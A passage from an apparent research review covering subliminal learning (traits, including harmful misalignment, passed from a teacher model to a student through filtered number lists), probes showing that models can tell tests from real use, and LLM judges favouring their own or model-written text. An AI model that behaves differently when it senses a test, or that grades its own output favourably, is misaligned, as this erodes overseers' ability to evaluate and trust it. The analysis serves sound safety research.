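In their best-known experiment, the *teacher* was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, instructed to love owls. They gave it short lists of numbers to continue and kept only answers that were numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a *student*, the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these answers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction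 did not have this effect.

In a more worrying version, the researchers fine-tuned the teacher to write insecure code, and this also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They filtered its number lists for format and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on a normal teacher's numbers. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning about mathematics problems.

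The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student were different models. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not a student from Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights, did affect each other. The numbers therefore can't simply contain a hidden message about owls that any capable model could decode.

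Cloud and colleagues explain the role of shared weights with a theorem. Suppose that the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and that a small training step moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon a$. The student then takes a small step $b$ to make its outputs more like the teacher's on some set of inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on those inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The difference between the two models' outputs is about $\varepsilon J a$, so a gradient step on the squared difference has the direction $J^\top J a$. With a small positive step size $\eta$,

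$$a \cdot b \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\; a^\top J^\top J a = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J a \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. Imitating the teacher on number lists moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and those weights also determine how the student answers questions about animals. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because the difference between their outputs then reflects every difference between the two networks.

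Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave the network a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning, then trained a student to match only those outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised over half of real digits, although it had never trained on one.

The theorem leaves some of the main result unexplained. It assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs, but the students in the language experiments were trained only on numbers sampled from the teacher. The owl teacher was also given an instruction in its prompt rather than different weights.

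Later work looked for the tokens that carry the trait. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) proposed that some tokens are entangled. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its activations, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely, and training on those numbers might then make "owl" more likely. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found that the effect depends mainly on *divergence tokens*, the tokens at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens, and doesn't require entanglement. Excluding divergence tokens from the training loss removed most of the transfer. Fine-tuning a single early layer was enough to produce the effect, but small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

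Divergence tokens resemble the evidence in the mixture argument, because they are positions where two possible sources make different predictions. But the student is trained only to imitate the numbers, which changes its weights without requiring it to identify the teacher that wrote them. When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists in a model's prompt instead of its training data, the model could not identify the trait. A model can thus absorb information about a generator without showing any sign of recognising it.

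This limits what content filters can achieve. Removing every mention of owls doesn't remove the trait, and a list of numbers contains few cues for a detector trained on chatbot prose. A record of which model generated each document would be more useful, since developers could then exclude data from a related model with known problems. The risk is probably greatest when developers train a model on output from a closely related one. This kind of transfer is less likely when a new model is trained from scratch on web text, because the text comes from many models and people and the new model usually starts from new random weights.

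### Familiar tests and artificial tests

Information about where a text came from also matters when researchers test models. Benchmark questions often end up in training data, and a model that has seen a question may remember its answer. This familiarity is different from a prompt's looking artificial, as these examples show:

| | Looks like ordinary use | Looks like a test |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | a forum question that someone reused in a benchmark | an old multiple-choice exam |
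| Not in the training data | a new message from a user | a scenario that a researcher has just invented |

A test question that leaked into the training data can raise a model's score even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. A model can't rely on memory in an invented scenario, but it may treat the scenario as implausible and behave differently than it would with a real user. These problems need separate fixes, such as removing leaked questions and making scenarios more realistic.

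Leakage also complicates the measurement of synthetic text. Visokay et al. and Graphite both estimated false alarm rates on pages from before ChatGPT, which are almost certainly human-written. But many of those pages may have been in the training data of the language models inside some detectors, which would raise the false alarm rates of detectors that flag text with low surprise. Visokay et al. partly allow for this by letting their detectors' error rates change once after 2021.

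*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, which come from ordinary use. The probes also separated real-world test prompts from real-world deployment prompts. They classified existing tests for deception as test-like, which suggests that models may already represent those tests as artificial.

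That result shows that the difference can be decoded, but the probes could be detecting several things. Tests often have a standard layout, with numbered options or an instruction to answer in a fixed form. Researchers also increasingly use language models to write test scenarios, while most deployment prompts come from people. A probe for tests might therefore partly detect synthetic text, or simply tidy prose.

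*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested the first of these possibilities by varying a prompt's purpose and format separately. The probes responded mainly to the typical structure of a benchmark and did not generalize to free-form prompts. This weakens the case that such probes detect a model's understanding of a prompt's purpose, although a model could still represent purpose in a way these probes missed.

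A similar experiment could separate purpose from authorship. People and models would each write some prompts for tests and some for ordinary use, all in the same format. A probe trained to detect tests should give similar scores to human-written and synthetic prompts with the same purpose. If it gave higher scores to the synthetic ones, it would be responding partly to who wrote them.

Identical prompts produce identical activations, so even a perfect probe could detect a test only from evidence in the prompt. Evaluators can therefore make tests harder to recognise by reusing real messages, but the model may have seen those messages in training if they have been published.

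## Whether models favour or trust their own outputs

Developers now use language models as *judges* to grade other models' answers, supply rewards during training and select training documents. A judge shows *self-preference* if it rates its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. Such a preference is evidence about authorship only if the text's origin causes the higher grade.

### Do judges prefer what they recognise?

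In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 BBC articles and 1,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In one test it had to say which summary it had written, and in another it had to say which it preferred. Models often favour an option because of where it appears, so each pair appeared in both orders. Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the order changed.

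The table shows the average probability that each model gave to its own summary, where guessing gives 0.5:

| | Recognition, BBC | Preference, BBC | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 was best at recognising its own summaries and also preferred them most. To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries of 500 CNN articles. On new CNN articles, its recognition score rose from 0.48 to 0.96 and its preference score from 0.43 to 0.97. On BBC articles, the scores rose to 0.76 and 0.79. Across all the fine-tuned models, preference rose roughly linearly with recognition.

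Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, lay on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues count this in favour of their hypothesis, but it also suggests a simpler explanation. After GPT-3.5 had learned to pick the longer CNN summary, its self-recognition score fell to 0.17 and its self-preference score to 0.19. The questions about length, authorship and preference had similar wording, and the answer was always "1" or "2", so the model may have learned to pick the longer summary whatever the question. Training on recognition could likewise have taught it to pick its own summary whatever the question.

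The experiment also had no independent measure of quality. Panickssery and colleagues point out that when two models judged the same pairs, their preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 1. If GPT-4 gives its own summary 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, a GPT-3.5 judge with the same standards should give its own summary 0.3. Each model therefore favoured its own summaries more than the other model did, but this could happen because the models have different standards, even if neither recognises its own text.

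### Do judges prefer what they can predict?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that LLM judges favour text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A judge would then favour its own text because that text is usually the most predictable to it.

They used a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two models' replies. Eight of the models then judged the same replies. Wataoka and colleagues defined a judge's bias as

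$$P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

GPT-4 had the largest bias, 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.52, while three of the weaker models had negative values. But some of GPT-4's 0.52 may not be favouritism. People preferred its reply in 1,960 (88%) of the 2,238 pairs behind these figures, so many of the pairs it lost were probably close calls, and even a fair judge would often disagree with people about those.

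Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies. Four of the six open models favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most of the six were about as likely to pick another model's reply as their own, as the predictability account implies.

The evidence is correlational, and these judges may favour predictable replies because those replies are also clearer or better organised. It also leaves out the most biased judge, because perplexities were unavailable for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Newer Llama models also favoured predictable replies more than people did, but the dataset had no human ratings of those models' own replies.

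### How much is just poor judging?

Some studies count how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong. But a judge that guesses because it can't tell which answer is right will do this half the time without any favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the two votes as self-preference.

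| Judge and task | Vote for own inferior answer | Vote for another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reading comprehension | 34% | 41% | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 38% | 33% | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice knowledge | 62% | 43% | +19 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method would have measured. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant, and larger models tended to have more remaining bias. GPT-4's result is notable because it comes from a rerun of Panickssery's summary experiment, but it is based on only 59 CNN articles, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

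The remaining bias might arise because a judge makes the same mistake when it answers and when it grades. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that were wrong in the same way as the judge's own. The results were noisier but consistent, so agreement with the wrong answer doesn't seem to explain all the bias. Their method can't detect a general preference for synthetic text, because the replacement answers also came from models.

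*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used a different control and still found a preference. In its test of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even after adjustments for the answer's position and the judge's general generosity. This makes it unlikely that the preference arose because the answers were better. However, a judge with distinctive standards would produce the same pattern. For example, a model that favours listing side effects first will write answers that way and rate such answers highly.

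### What the explanations predict

Changing the labels or the wording can help to separate recognition of authorship, ease of prediction and better text:

| Change to the test | Judge recognises authorship | Judge favours predictable text | Text is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels that name the authors | preference follows the label | little change | little change |
| Reword the judge's text at equal quality | preference falls | preference falls | no change |
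| Match the texts on predictability | preference remains | preference disappears | preference remains |
| Use an unrelated judge | preference disappears | preference depends on that judge's predictions | preference remains |

Panickssery and colleagues swapped the source labels on the summaries. On BBC articles, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with reversed ones, so it mostly followed the label. On CNN articles, its preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2's preference did not follow the labels on either set of articles.

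*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of labels by removing the judges' own wording. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 pre-written sentences. The models then graded the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model made characteristic choices, and a simple classifier identified which of the ten had made a given selection with 51% accuracy.

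Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average grades. After controlling for differences in the quality of the models' selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. This figure excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same grades. Including them raised it to 0.18, but an analysis that let the effect vary between judges again found no significant preference.

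The labels had a much larger effect. Selections marked "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than those marked "another language model", regardless of their true source. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Labelling research proposals as the judge's own raised their overall grades by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered their feasibility grades by 0.12.

So judges use information about authorship when they are given it. This doesn't show that they infer authorship themselves, and they showed no self-preference without labels, which suggests that they didn't infer it here. Chae and colleagues also take this lack of self-preference as evidence against the predictability account, since each judge should find its own selections the most familiar. This is a weak test, because the sentences were pre-written and in random order, so their token probabilities would hardly depend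 on who had selected them.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by contrast, revealing which model wrote each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. Model names might explain the difference, because a name conveys a model's reputation as well as identifying the judge's own text. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so Gemini appeared to penalise its own answers.

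### Disguising the author

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), five models answered reading-comprehension questions and explained their reasoning. Each then judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. When the judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between recognising that answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63.

Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in a judge model's own answer with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognising their answers and less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. The edits had much less effect when the same models judged answers by two other models, and human raters saw no difference in quality, so the edits hadn't simply made the answers worse.

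This result counts against the claim that judges prefer their own text only because it is better, but it doesn't show whether they recognise that text or just favour predictable text. A synonym swap usually makes a text less probable to the model that wrote it, which is the principle behind DetectGPT, so a judge that favoured predictable text would react to the swap in the same way. Separating the two explanations would require another condition, in which the edited answer is as predictable as the original.

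Mahbub and Feng next had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges became better at picking out their own answers and more likely to prefer them when they were wrong, although both the recognition account and the predictability account imply that self-preference should fall. Mahbub and Feng suggest that with the difference in style gone, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. Shared belief is then a further possible explanation for self-preference, and it requires neither recognition nor low perplexity.

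Another experiment separated style from belief by pairing the judge's chosen option with reasoning written by the competitor, and the competitor's option with reasoning written by the judge. The three stronger models became more willing to accept the competitor's option when they had written the argument for it. Style therefore mattered even when the argument contradicted the judge's earlier answer, although stronger models may also just write more convincing arguments.

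Barkhordar and Thapa test the effect of style more cleanly by using code, which can still work after its appearance changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own code to DeepSeek-V3's in 75% of pairs, while a neutral judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred Claude's in 63%. Much of this 12-point gap reflected a preference for documented code. Claude also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when neither solution was its own.

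On code stripped of such cues, the gap fell to −1 point, even though a trained classifier could still identify which model wrote the code. This is evidence against the idea that Claude favoured its own code because it recognised it. GPT-5 showed no self-preference even on the original code. It chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 70.9% of the time, and Gemini chose GPT-5's solution over DeepSeek's 70.5% of the time.

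*Beyond the Surface* (2025) used neutral models to control for quality and found that response style and the judge's post-training data both affect self-preference. Overall, these results are weaker evidence than the original experiment that models favour their own outputs because they recognise them. Judges respond to authorship labels, but without labels, most of their self-preference seems to come from weak judging, quality, style or shared beliefs.

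### Is an internal signal of authorship responsible?

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference by steering. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own summaries of BBC articles with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers subtracted Llama's average activation during biased verdicts from its average during unbiased ones, then added the difference to its activations while it judged new pairs.

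With authorship hidden, the vector reversed 97% of Llama's unjustified votes for itself, but it also reversed 87% of the justified ones and 23% of Llama's correct votes for GPT-3.5. A vector that made the model vote for the other summary would have a similar effect. Fine-tuning on the correct verdicts was more selective, correcting 49% of the unjustified votes and reversing about 10% of the correct ones.

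The vector came from verdicts, not from known authorship, so the experiment can't show that a representation of authorship caused the bias. The "I wrote this" vector found by Ackerman and Panickssery has a similar limitation. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured lower entropy on a model's own text but did not test whether the lower entropy affects grades.

None of these studies connects self-preference to an independently identified authorship signal. Researchers could test for a connection by fitting an authorship direction on labelled texts, deleting it from the judge's activations while the judge grades new texts, and comparing the effect with that of deleting random directions. If recognition causes self-preference, the bias should shrink while the judge's accuracy on other models' texts stays the same. The direction would have to distinguish the judge's own text from other models' text, because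 a direction for synthetic text in general would test whether the judge prefers synthetic text, whichever model wrote it.

### Preference for synthetic text in general

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between two products or two scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the item with the generated description. Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds* reports that the pattern also held for film summaries and models preferred generated product descriptions more than people did.

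The main confound is that the generated descriptions may be better. Comparing the models' choices with people's partly addresses this, since better text should also appeal to human readers, but people and models may value different things in a product description. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own descriptions. This suggests that the models share a preference for model-written prose, which doesn't require any of them to recognise its own output.

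Such a preference could affect who gets hired. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models that screen applicants favour résumés resembling their own output. FeedBagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarises a February 2026 version of the paper. In simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified ones. Some of that advantage may come from better résumés, since a model's rewriting may improve a résumé without changing the candidate's qualifications. The models also preferred their own résumés to those written by other models, a pattern that did not appear with the product descriptions.

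Search systems can favour synthetic text without judging its quality. A neural retriever turns a query and each passage into vectors, then ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the query's. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared human-written passages with versions that language models had rewritten without changing the meaning. The retrievers tended to rank the rewritten versions higher. A rewrite may match the query more closely because it expresses the main point with less distracting detail, whether or not the retriever represents who wrote it.

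Models may also trust generated text more when they use it to answer questions. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), Tan, Sun and colleagues gave models one generated passage and one retrieved passage, only one of which contained the correct answer. The models tended to follow the generated passage even when it was wrong. However, the generated passages were more similar to the questions, and the retrieved ones were often incomplete because the search system had cut documents into pieces. Either difference could produce the preference without the models judging whether a passage was generated.

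### Judges and filters in practice

Authorship labels alone can change a judge's grades. Hiding them is an easy precaution, but it doesn't remove preferences for style and content. Changing the grading criteria may not help much either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that removing the rubric, the list of criteria judges had to apply, did not weaken self-preference.

Roytburg's results suggest that developers should worry most about questions the judge can't answer itself. On those, a stronger judge or an objective check, such as running the code, would help more than disguising the author. Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and giving less weight to a judge's score when the text is unusually predictable to that judge.

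The judges in such a panel should come from different developers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour models from their own family. But even unrelated models may all favour model-written text, and averaging their grades won't remove a shared bias. To measure this bias, developers need human ratings or objective results for at least a sample of texts.

A shared bias affects which documents a model keeps when it filters training data. If 24% of the documents are synthetic and the filter keeps 60% of those but only 40% of the human-written ones, the synthetic share rises to 32%. That may be reasonable if the synthetic documents are more accurate or useful. But if the filter selects for a familiar style, it discards good human writing and makes the training data less varied.

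A developer can test for this by having a model reword some of the human-written documents that the filter rejected, without adding or correcting anything. If the filter then accepts many of them, it is selecting for model-like prose.
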